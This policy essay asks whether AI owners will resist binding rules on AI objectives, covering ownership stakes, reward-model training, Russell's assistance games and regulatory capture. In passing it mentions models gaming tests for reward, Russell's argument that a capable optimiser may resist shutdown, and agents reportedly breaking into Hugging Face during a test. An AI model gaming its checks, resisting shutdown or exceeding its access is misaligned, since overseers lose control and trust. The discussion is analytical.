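# Will those with the largest stakes in AI steer it toward the common good?

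## Who holds the stakes, and what a rule on an AI system's goals would be

General-purpose AI systems, such as the large models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of task. A few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable ones. Governments in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere are deciding how much to restrict these companies by law, and the companies take part by lobbying, giving expert testimony and, in the US, making election donations.

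Some people argue that the owners of advanced AI have so much money at risk that they will resist binding rules (requirements that an authority can enforce with penalties), especially any rule on what goals an AI system may have. Others think light rules serve the public best, in which case the owners' resistance may do no harm. Some developers say they want to be bound, because competition stops any one of them from holding back alone. All of these positions depend on who owns advanced AI and how much they could lose.

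### The owners

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, offers the clearest view of the stakes because it had to publish its accounts and ownership before first selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion counting existing shares, and about $1.5 trillion including those that options and other claims could add. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, some 27 times that revenue, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A company with such large commitments needs its sales to keep growing, and it would still owe most of the money if a law slowed them.

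Anthropic's seven founders each hold roughly 240 million shares. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, valued each holding at about $20 billion on the second day of trading. All seven have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropic causes, though the pledge is not legally binding. Even a founder who keeps it has a reason to want a high share price, because the causes would then receive more. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, estimated that 5,300 employees hold $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, with at least 400 early hires at $100 million or more.

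More than 400 venture investors hold shares in the company, and none owns more than 5%. Their shares gained value quickly. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that a funding round led by the venture firm Lightspeed in March 2025 valued the company at $61.5 billion.

Anthropic's largest outside owners, Amazon (14.6%) and Google (13.4%), are cloud companies that also sell rival models. In *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, Lichtenberg (2026) put their combined paper gain at roughly $260 billion. Anthropic must also spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44% of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, where the cloud company keeps a fee. The chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC joined Google and Microsoft in a $26 billion private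 purchase of Anthropic shares at the offer price. The chip companies profit when any AI developer buys more hardware, so their interest in regulation goes beyond their shares in Anthropic.

Financial stakes and control are separate at Anthropic. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a jointly owned company. A separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, has the power to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. This gives directors legal protection if they accept a rule that costs the company money, but the public cannot enforce the balancing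 duty because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over it.

Figures for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, are less certain because it has not yet sold shares to the public. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* both rely on unnamed sources for the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion. In March the company had raised money at a valuation of $852 billion. Its investors include SoftBank, Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund, Andreessen Horowitz and backers from the United Arab Emirates. The last full breakdown of ownership dates from October 2025, when The American Bazaar reported 26% for the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, about 27% for Microsoft and 47% for staff and other investors. The Foundation kept control of the business, according to The Decoder's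 *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Later funding rounds will have changed these shares.

Politics may already be affecting how much investors will pay for AI companies. OpenAI first sought $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then scaled back. Hindustan Times linked investors' cooler mood to worries about infrastructure spending and to possible new obstacles to data-centre construction after the US midterm elections. Nobody can say how much of the drop each cause explains. A rule that cut Anthropic's market value by a tenth would cost Amazon about $16 billion and each founder about $2 billion.

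Public officials can also have stakes in AI. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Nvidia are among the largest companies in widely used share indices, so an official with an ordinary pension fund gains a little when they do well, and one with a concentrated holding gains a lot. The STOCK Act of 2012 requires members of the US Congress to disclose their trades in individual shares. Disclosure reveals conflicts of interest, but it is much harder to establish whether a conflict swayed a vote.

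### How an AI system gets its objective

An AI system's objective is the result its training or instructions steer it towards, such as a high user rating or a completed task. Today's models have objectives with several layers, and the developer chooses each one.

In the first stage of training, the developer adjusts a very large neural network until it is good at predicting the next word, or part of a word, across an enormous body of text. The network can then continue almost any passage, but nothing in this stage makes it helpful, honest or safe.

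Next come human ratings. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. A common method fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores two points above B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. The main model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The system therefore learns to produce whatever the raters tend to approve of, including answers that agree with them if they like those.

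Developers don't need the rater when a task has a checkable result. They can reward a mathematical answer that matches the known solution, or code that passes its tests. These task rewards are easy to apply at scale, but they have a similar weakness, because code that merely games the tests earns the same reward as code that works.

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Both describe, among other things, what the model should put first when instructions conflict. Developers use such texts to produce training examples and to grade answers. Businesses that build products on the model then add their own instructions.

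A regulator would have to infer a chatbot's goal from the instructions to raters, the reward scores, the written guidelines and the business measures a company uses to decide which version to release, because the goal isn't written in any single line of code. If managers keep choosing the version that brings users back most often, repeat use is part of the objective even if nobody has written it down.

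### Russell's standard model and his alternative

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, argued in *If We Succeed* (2022) that AI researchers have built on a mistaken idea of what an intelligent machine should do. In what he calls the standard model, people define an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. For example, a route planner minimises travel time, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and reward, maximises the total reward it can expect.

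This works well for chess, where the rules define winning completely. Outside such settings, Russell argues, people cannot write down everything they care about, and the machine gives no weight to whatever they leave out. A more capable machine makes the problem worse because it finds more ways to raise its score by sacrificing things the score omits. It may also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since a machine that is off cannot reach its goal. The argument requires only a capable optimiser with an incomplete instruction, not a machine with desires of its own.

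In his alternative, the machine's task is to satisfy human preferences about which it has incomplete information. It assigns probabilities to a range of possible preferences and updates those probabilities as it observes what people choose, say, ask for and forbid. Researchers formalise this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine act together, both do better when the person's preferences are met, and only the person knows those preferences.

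Such a machine has a reason to defer, which a small calculation shows. Suppose a booking assistant is considering a hotel. It gives a 60% chance that the booking is worth +10 to the user and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Booking at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, and the user turns down a bad booking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so asking is best. In general, where *U* is the unknown value of the action to the person,

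E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of letting the person decide, and the right side is the most value the machine can get by acting alone. The advantage disappears once the machine is certain what *U* is. It also shrinks if people often misjudge their own interests, because the calculation assumed a user who refuses every bad booking.

Russell lists several open difficulties. People sometimes act against their own preferences, and a machine has to avoid concluding, for example, that a chess player who blundered into a loss wanted to lose. Preferences also change, and a machine could nudge people towards ones that are easier to satisfy. And most actions affect more than one person, so somebody has to decide whose preferences count and how to weigh them, because a machine that deferred perfectly to its owner could still do a great deal of harm to everyone else.

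Current systems fall somewhere between the two models. Training on ratings estimates what people want from the choices they make, and a chatbot can ask a question or accept a correction while in use. But the developer usually turns the estimate into a score and trains the model to maximise it, which is still the standard model with a better-informed objective. Russell wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and his forecast that the field would swing back from deep learning towards systems built on logic and probability has not yet come true. His case against fixed objectives doesn't depend on that forecast. Neither does his reason for thinking the matter urgent, which is that the incentives to build such machines are huge. He valued the prize at $13.5 quadrillion.

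### Disclosure, testing and objectives

If a developer trains a chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible, a concerned legislature could intervene in quite different ways.

A rule on an AI system's goals could require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A disclosure law for the talkative chatbot would make its developer tell the public how it trains the system, but would not restrict the training.

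It could impose testing and safety duties. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose the widest risks to test those models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to reduce the risks they find. Under such a duty, the chatbot's developer would have to measure the harm to users and act to reduce it, but could choose how.

The law could instead set a rule on objectives, which is a legal requirement about what a system may be optimised for or how its goals are set. Under such a rule, the developer would have to stop training for time spent in conversation, or at least stop ranking it above the user's welfare. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill with a provision like this, which would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that foreseeably put engagement ahead of the bill's safety limits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed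 it.

These categories overlap somewhat. A duty to reduce harm can force a developer to change what it trains for, and the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems based on their objective or effect. Still, most AI law in force imposes disclosure, testing and safety duties, so there is little evidence about how companies respond to rules on objectives. A company's campaign against a testing bill is only indirect evidence of how it would treat a limit on what its models may pursue.

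### What would count as regulatory capture

Critics of industry influence often allege regulatory capture, and the term needs a definition strict enough that such a claim could be shown to be false. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study based on expert interviews, Wei, Ezell and colleagues set two conditions for capture. The policy outcome must go against the public interest, and it must result from industry's influence on policymakers.

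Lobbying alone meets neither condition. A company may lobby and lose, or it may win and improve the law, for instance by showing officials that a proposed test does not measure what they think it measures. Wei and colleagues therefore consider some industry participation desirable, especially in a technical field where government lacks expertise.

A law that suits the industry does not prove capture either. Legislators might have passed it without any company's help, because they wanted investment, distrusted regulators or misunderstood the technology. A bad law passed for those reasons is an ordinary policy failure. To show capture, a critic has to argue that the outcome would have been different without the industry's efforts, which is hard because most of the relevant conversations take place in private.

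People can also make the accusation against both strict and weak AI laws. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established companies welcome strict rules such as licensing because the rules keep newcomers out. Later scholars added the case in which companies obtain rules that are too weak, or no rules at all. The strength of an AI law therefore does not settle which accusation is right.

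Applying the definition also requires some view of the common good, meaning the interests of everyone AI affects, including people who own none of it. When Wei and colleagues asked their experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. None of the other goals, which included innovation, competitiveness, fairness and privacy, came up in more than seven. Suppose companies persuade a legislature to drop a testing requirement, and new products reach patients and schools sooner but with more undetected faults. Even if two people agree on every fact about the lobbying, one who puts harm prevention first will see capture, while one who thinks delay kills more people than the faults do will see good advice that the legislature was right to take.

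## The argument that large stakeholders will resist binding rules

The simplest case for expecting resistance starts from self-interest:

1. Advanced AI is worth an enormous amount to the people and companies that own it.
2. A rule on objectives would delay some of that money or reduce it.
3. The owners would bear only part of any harm their systems cause.
4. The owners can influence whether a rule passes and what it contains.
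5. So they will resist it.

Stuart Russell has argued for several of these steps in different places, and economists worked out others long before today's AI companies existed. The argument holds even if the owners mean well. A founder who sincerely believes her product helps people will tend to think a rule that slows it down is a mistake, and will probably notice the rule's faults sooner than the product's.

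### The size of the prize

Russell's figure of $13.5 quadrillion is a value for the whole world economy. He supposed that general-purpose AI could raise everyone on Earth to a living standard that people in a rich country would call respectable, which he set, somewhat arbitrarily, at the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would have to rise from $76 trillion a year to $750 trillion, a gain of $674 trillion every year. He then discounted future income at 5% a year, because money that arrives later is worth less today. A fixed yearly sum that continues for ever is worth that sum divided by the discount rate, so

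$674 trillion / 0.05 ≈ $13,500 trillion = $13.5 quadrillion.

Russell calculated that the value would fall to $9.4 quadrillion if the technology took ten years to phase in, and to $6.8 quadrillion if it took twenty. On the same assumptions, a one-year delay would cost about $640 trillion, more than eight times the world's yearly output when he wrote. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, gave US senators a rounded figure of $14 quadrillion. He called current AI investment a rounding error beside that value, which he compared to a magnet that pulls harder as developers get closer.

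Russell's estimate is sensitive to its assumptions (a discount rate of 10% would halve it), and most of the money would go to people who own no AI, through higher living standards. The argument depends on the owners' gains, which are far smaller. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion on the wider count of its shares, or one nine-thousandth of Russell's figure. Investors evidently expect the total gains to be smaller or later than he calculated, or expect customers and competitors to take nearly all of them. Still, $1.5 trillion is enough to give owners a strong reason to care about a law.

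The owners of AI partly control how much of its gains they keep. Russell warned that corporations, elites or countries may try to hoard general-purpose AI and its benefits. An owner who expects to keep most of the gains has more to lose from a restrictive rule than one who expects competition to push prices down.

### What a rule on objectives could cost

A disclosure law mostly takes staff time, while a rule on objectives can cut revenue directly. Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month and 95% of subscribers renew each month. The average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400. Now suppose the law stops the developer from training the chatbot to bring people back, and renewals slip to 94%. The average stay drops to just under 17 months and revenue per subscriber to about $333, so a one-point drop in the renewal rate cuts that revenue by a sixth. These numbers are invented, and renewals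 could instead rise if people trusted the new version more.

Social media is the nearest large example of a business built on such an objective. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts a person sees, are designed to increase clicks or time on the platform. Russell told the senators that these algorithms are very simple but that very large corporations protect them. He also argued that the algorithms increase clicks or time by gradually making users' tastes more predictable. His evidence for this came from theory and simulations, and he blamed the companies' secrecy for the lack of large experiments that could settle the question.

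The cost could be much higher if the law put the burden of proof on the developer. Russell wants providers to show that a system meets safety criteria before they sell it, and if they cannot, "so be it". That would be hard to show for a language model, which learns by imitating human writing. People write to persuade, sell, court and so on, and Russell thinks the model may pick up some of those goals. He said nobody had a way to find out which ones. A developer who had to rule out a forbidden goal might therefore lose months or years of sales.

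Yet Russell also conceded that researchers did not understand the technology well enough to write the design standard he eventually wanted to make compulsory. He said this applied to his own proposal, assistance games, as well. In the meantime he asked for bans on particular behaviours, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers. A company that opposed a compulsory design for AI objectives in 2023 could have cited Russell, one of the field's best-known advocates of regulation.

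Investors' reaction to the US midterm elections gives a rough idea of how much the mere prospect of regulation costs owners. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) linked growing fears of more scrutiny of AI to the Democrats' large gains, and the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on 5 November. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported that prospective buyers had valued Anthropic at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion before the fall and were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion afterwards. If fear of regulation caused even a quarter of that $200 billion drop, it cost the owners $50 billion on paper.

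Nobody has shown that it did. The same buyers had already cut their estimates from as much as $2 trillion in October, after the company briefed them on its finances, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day of trading. The restrictions that worried investors also mainly concerned data-centre construction, so this is weak evidence about rules on objectives.

### Why owners would go faster than everyone else would choose

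A small model shows what happens when owners bear only part of the harm. Let *x* be the pace at which a company develops and releases AI, *B(x)* the owner's gain, and *H(x)* the harm to everyone. The owner bears a share *s* of that harm, somewhere between none of it (0) and all of it (1). The owner therefore wants the largest possible value of

B(x) − sH(x).

A small increase in pace adds B′ to the owner's gain and H′ to the total harm, of which the owner bears sH′. The owner benefits from speeding up while B′ is greater than sH′, and so stops where B′ = sH′. Somebody who counted all of the harm would stop at a slower pace, where B′ = H′.

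To see the size of the gap, take B(x) = 12x − x² and H(x) = 2x², both in billions of dollars.

| Share of harm the owner bears | Pace the owner chooses | Owner's net gain | Owner's gain minus all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| 50% | 3 | $18 billion | $9 billion |
| 25% | 4 | $24 billion | $0 |
| 10% | 5 | $30 billion | −$15 billion |

Now suppose a legislature proposes to cap the pace at 2. The net gain of an owner that bears 10% of the harm would fall from $30 billion to $19.2 billion. The owner would be willing to spend up to $10.8 billion to stop the rule, even though the rule would improve the overall result by $27 billion.

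The curves are made up, and real companies and regulators don't know the shape of *H*. The model also leaves out benefits that go to people other than owners, which would make a faster pace better for the public. But an owner who escapes some of the harm will want to go too fast under any curves where each extra unit of speed brings a smaller gain and more harm than the last.

Several things keep *s* low in practice. A company worth $1.4 trillion that caused a $14 trillion disaster could pay for a tenth of it at most, and its shareholders would lose only the value of their shares. Other harms are hard to trace to a particular model. Some people who lose out, such as a translator whose clients switch to a chatbot, usually have no legal claim against the developer.

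Russell's proposed penalties would raise the owner's share. *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he wants governments to remove an offending system from the market immediately and fine its developer 10% of annual revenue. The fine alone might not deter a company whose value rests on future growth. A tenth of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $3.3 billion, or roughly 0.2% of its value at the offer price. Removal from the market is the greater threat, because the company would lose its sales but still have to pay for computing. Russell told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that compulsory recalls would give companies a very strong incentive to understand how their systems work (FedScoop, *Billions flooding into private AI creation poses regulatory challenge, lawmakers told*, 2023).

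### A few large losers and millions of small winners

The owners may be better placed than the public to fight over a rule, even if it would do the public more good than it costs the owners. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a law that helps all its members, those who did nothing benefit as much as those who did the work, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member may gain enough to make acting alone worthwhile, and members can see who is shirking. In a group of millions, each person gains only a little and no single contribution makes a visible difference. Olson thought that such groups would mostly stay unorganised unless somebody could compel people to join or offer them a private benefit, such as the insurance a trade union gives its members.

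An illustrative calculation shows how far apart the two sides can be. Take a company valued at $1.4 trillion, which is the figure that ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) gave for Anthropic on the day before its listing. Suppose a proposed rule would take 1% off its value. The rule would then cost its owners

0.01 × $1.4 trillion = $14 billion.

If a lobbying campaign lowers the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point, its expected benefit to the owners is

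0.01 × $14 billion = $140 million.

A campaign that lowers the chance of the rule passing by one percentage point pays for itself if it costs less than $140 million. One founder with $20 billion of shares would lose $200 million if the rule passed, so the same reduction is worth $2 million to that founder alone.

Suppose the same rule would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $30 billion, more than twice what the rule costs the company. But a one-percentage-point change in its chance of passing is worth only a dollar to each person, and few people would spend an evening reading a bill for a dollar.

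The calculation assumes that money changes the odds by a known amount, which is the hardest thing to establish about lobbying, and that the other side doesn't respond. An expensive campaign can make voters suspicious and so make a bill more likely to pass. The calculation also leaves out Olson's problem among the companies themselves, since each would like its rivals to pay for a campaign that protects them all. The 1% loss is also an assumption, and some rules would increase a company's value, for example by reassuring customers or by burdening its competitors more.

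Large, scattered groups sometimes win. In 1966 the US Congress imposed safety standards on car makers after the lawyer Ralph Nader campaigned against the industry's designs. Elected politicians can gain votes by taking up a cause that no citizen would find worth organising alone, and wealthy donors can pay for a campaign that ordinary supporters would not. Olson's theory is therefore better at explaining why small groups with large stakes have an advantage than at predicting which side will win.

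The theory doesn't predict what kind of rule the organised few will want, either. Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, draws on Olson in *Law Proofing the Future* to argue against new technology laws. Like Stigler, Dickinson expects established companies to turn new rules to their advantage. Someone who accepts Olson's reasoning could thus expect the owners of AI to block binding rules or to help write them.

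Russell thinks that the technology industry has mostly used its influence to block regulation. At the CogX festival in London in September 2023, he said that governments had been "lulled into inactivity" by decades of hearing that regulation stifles innovation. Other speakers there plainly believed that warning. Alex Younger, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, argued that over-regulation could leave Britain dependent on China, and he linked Europe's lack of giant technology companies to its tougher stance. Taylor noted that many of the large companies had supported AI legislation in some form, and quoted a Google document that called self-regulation vital but insufficient. The repetition Russell complained of could reflect successful lobbying, but it is equally possible that officials heard the argument many times and found it convincing.

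The industry's money also gives it an advantage in expertise. Russell told the 2023 Senate hearing that no government agency could match the resources going into AI. He put investment in start-ups pursuing human-like systems at roughly $10 billion a month, about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation.

A more recent version of the argument accounts for companies that constantly talk about regulation. In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) argues that AI leaders have to describe the technology as transformative to raise capital, but the more transformative it is, the less plausible it becomes that private companies should be the ones to guide it. Mulgan, a former policy chief to the British prime minister Tony Blair, believes the leaders get around this problem by funding interesting work that has little effect on policy. His examples are university centres on AI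 ethics, but never on governance, and research on model safety that the leaders offer as a substitute for legislation. In his view, this work draws in talented people who might otherwise have worked on enforceable rules.

His account fits the facts he cites, but it depends on a claim about motive that is hard to check. A company that paid for safety research because it was worried about safety would look much the same from the outside. One of his main examples, the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, was also a government initiative.

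### The tobacco precedent

Cigarette makers' motives are unusually well documented because lawsuits made their internal papers public. In December 1953, after researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the main US tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month they published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers. In it they accepted responsibility for people's health, placed it above every other business consideration, and promised to fund research and cooperate with health officials.

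The tobacco companies' internal papers contradicted their public statements. In 1963 the general counsel of one company, Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. A 1969 document from the same company contains the phrase "Doubt is our product". In April 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies testified to a committee of the US Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking and had designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction.

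Kessler's finding about nicotine is the closest parallel to a harmful AI objective, because the companies had designed cigarettes to keep people smoking at the expense of their health. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration broad authority over cigarettes until 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking and cancer, and even then it barred the agency from requiring companies to cut nicotine to zero.

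The shared-harm model fits this history well. Smokers and their families suffered the illness, and before the 1990s the companies had paid them almost nothing in damages. The companies' share of the harm rose sharply when the states sued. In 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. By 2009 Philip Morris, the market leader, supported a bill to regulate tobacco federally. Its main competitors opposed the bill, complaining that the limits on advertising would lock in Philip Morris's lead. So even in this industry, the largest company came to support a binding rule, though the rule may have suited it.

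The tobacco industry shows that companies with a great deal to lose can mislead the public for decades. It doesn't show how often companies do so, because people choose it as a precedent for how bad its conduct was. By contrast, the chemical company DuPont, a leading producer of the CFCs that damage the ozone layer, fought restrictions on them for years but came out in favour of international limits in 1986. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. By then it was developing substitutes to sell.

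AI also differs from tobacco in two relevant ways. General-purpose AI already does useful work, whereas cigarettes offer their users little beyond relief from the craving they cause. And tobacco executives publicly denied the danger of their product, while the heads of several AI companies signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

### From having an incentive to acting on it

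The argument is weakest in its final step, from "they have an incentive to resist" to "they will resist". People often pass up money, and owners of AI have several reasons to want rules.

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the system's owners too, but sharing the danger gives a selfish owner much less reason for caution than the danger warrants. Suppose that moving faster would earn a founder an extra $2 billion and add a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. US agencies value safety measures on the assumption that an ordinary American would want roughly $13,000 to accept that much extra risk of death. A very rich founder might want a thousand times as much, or $13 million, but $2 billion is about 150 times that. A purely selfish founder could therefore fully believe in the danger and still go ahead, even though the risk amounts to about eight million expected deaths.

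Most founders are presumably not purely selfish, and many say they entered the field because of safety. Russell believes the leaders of the main AI companies would like to stop. *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying in February 2026 that each of them "wants to disarm" but that investors would fire any who did so alone. He said some had told him this privately, so outsiders have to rely on his account.

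The threat of dismissal is weaker at some companies than at others. Anthropic's voting arrangements would make it difficult for outside investors to remove a chief executive who slowed down. They could still decline to put in more money, which would quickly hurt a company with Anthropic's spending commitments. Employees can also apply pressure. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pushed for his return, and he was back within days. The board had cited his lack of candour, not a dispute over safety, but the episode showed that people with large stakes can force a reversal even when a board has formal control.

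If Russell is right about what the leaders want, they have a reason to welcome a rule that binds all their competitors at once. A company that would lose customers by slowing down alone might lose very few if its competitors had to slow down too.

Liability and reputation can also bring an owner's interests closer to the public's. In 2022, Russell himself expected economic incentives to favour strict standards early in the development of AI, because one bad failure would damage the whole industry as well as the company responsible. Investors with broad holdings have a similar interest. A pension fund with shares in banks, hospitals and retailers loses money if an AI company's product harms those businesses, so it bears more of the total harm than a founder whose wealth is all in one firm. But such funds seldom direct an AI company's lobbying.

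Resistance will therefore probably vary with the rule. Owners have the least reason to resist a rule against a disaster that would harm them too, as long as the rule also binds their rivals. They have the most reason to resist a rule that cuts their revenue to prevent harm to other people, especially people who cannot sue. A ban on training chatbots to keep teenagers talking would be a rule of this second kind, as would many other rules on training objectives.

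The argument becomes impossible to refute if a company's opposition to a bill counts as proof of self-interest and its support counts as proof that it has captured the regulator. A fair test needs a rule that limits what the company's systems may pursue, costs the company money, and binds it at least as tightly as its competitors. If a major owner campaigned for such a rule when it could have stayed quiet, that would be good evidence that the argument is wrong about that owner.

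## The argument that light regulation serves the common good

People who favour light regulation mostly accept that AI's owners want to make money, but deny that this sets the owners against the public. Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, which has invested in OpenAI and many smaller AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) quotes Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. He argues that markets work without good intentions because a seller has to offer something the buyer wants. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a16z makes a similar claim about itself. It says its funds run for 10 to 20 years, so a boom in unsafe or misleading products would hurt its own investors.

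A long horizon gives a16z a reason to protect its customers' trust, but less reason to care about people who are harmed by a product they never bought. The case for light rules therefore depends mostly on how much AI benefits the public and how much of that benefit strict rules would destroy.

### Who gets the value of an invention

Andreessen calls innovation philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio", because *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, it can hold its price near the old level for a while and keep the saving. Then rivals copy the method, the price falls and customers get the saving.

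Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profit margins in US business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the saving in the first year. He assumed that this share then shrank by about 20% a year, which fits data on how long companies keep renewing their patents. After ten years an innovator would keep less than one cent of each dollar saved, while customers would still enjoy the lower price. If the economy grows by 3% a year and future money is worth 10% less with each year of waiting, a simplified version of the calculation is

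share kept = 0.07 × (0.10 − 0.03) / (0.10 − 0.03 + 0.20) ≈ 1.8%.

Nordhaus's own central figure was 2.2%, and his alternatives ran from 1.3% to 3.3%.

The estimate counts only profits above the normal return on an investment, so it understates what owners stand to lose from a strict law, which could wipe out their normal return as well. It is also an average, and industries vary. Nordhaus noted that drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of their products, while farming grew far more productive without making farmers or equipment makers especially profitable.

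AI companies could keep either a small or a large share of the value they create. Nordhaus expected innovators to keep little of the value of information because it is so cheap to copy. But few companies can afford to train a frontier model. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, wrote in a September 2026 post that OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly at the frontier, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). If Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation were 2.2% of the value it will create, the total would be about $68 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year. The comparison is rough because part of the valuation is an ordinary return on money invested, but investors probably expect Anthropic to keep a larger share than past innovators did.

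A more serious limit is that Nordhaus's model leaves out harm to third parties. It splits the savings from cheaper production between sellers and buyers. In the model, a factory that cut its costs by dumping waste in a river would count as an innovator whose customers got most of the benefit.

### When the owner's pace is too slow

Benefits to users still belong in the earlier model, in which an owner gains *B(x)* from pace *x* and bears a share *s* of the total harm *H(x)*. Let *E(x)* be the benefit to everybody other than the owner. The best pace for society is where

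B′ + E′ = H′,

but the owner still stops where B′ = sH′. At that point, a little more speed would bring other people a benefit of E′ and a harm of (1 − s)H′. If the benefit is larger, the owner is going too slowly. If the harm is larger, the owner is going too fast.

With the same invented curves as before, an owner who bears 10% of the harm chooses a pace of 5. The table adds a fixed gain to users for each unit of pace and shows how a legal cap of 2 would then change the overall result.

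| Users' gain per unit of pace | Best pace for everyone | Owner's pace | Effect of a cap at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2 | 5 | +$27 billion |
| $6 billion | 3 | 5 | +$9 billion |
| $18 billion | 5 | 5 | −$27 billion |
| $30 billion | 7 | 5 | −$63 billion |

A selfish owner can be too cautious. At Nordhaus's ratio, other people would gain about 44 times as much as the owner, so the owner's pace could be too fast only if the harm were very large.

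Many supporters of strict rules think that AI could kill a large part of humanity. Cheaper software would not make up for that. Experts disagree widely on the factual questions of how likely such a catastrophe is and whether a given rule would make it less likely.

Sacks argues that the law already makes developers bear much of the harm. He wrote that they face huge product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. He pointed to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. Liability does raise *s*, but a company can't pay out more than it is worth.

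The model also adds up everyone's gains and losses in dollars, which is a value judgement. Suppose a chatbot saves ten million people a few minutes a day and worsens the depression of a few hundred teenagers. The total may be positive, but many people would say convenience for some users cannot justify serious injury to others.

### What delay costs

Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He expects AI to reduce deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. Even Russell, who wants strict rules, calculated that a one-year delay would cost an enormous amount of money.

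A rough comparison shows when a delay might still be worthwhile. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. Imagine that a safety rule delays by one year an AI system that would prevent all of those deaths. There are about 8.2 billion people alive, so on a simple count of lives the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by

1.2 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 1 in 7,000.

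Nobody can measure such a small change in risk. People also disagree about how to weigh the lives at stake. Someone who gives weight to future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Andreessen uses the word "murder", which equates failing to save a person with killing one, but most legal systems distinguish between the two.

The argument from lost lives applies to rules that slow down useful AI in general, but not to a rule against training children's chatbots to prolong conversations, which would not delay a cancer drug.

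### Fifty sets of rules

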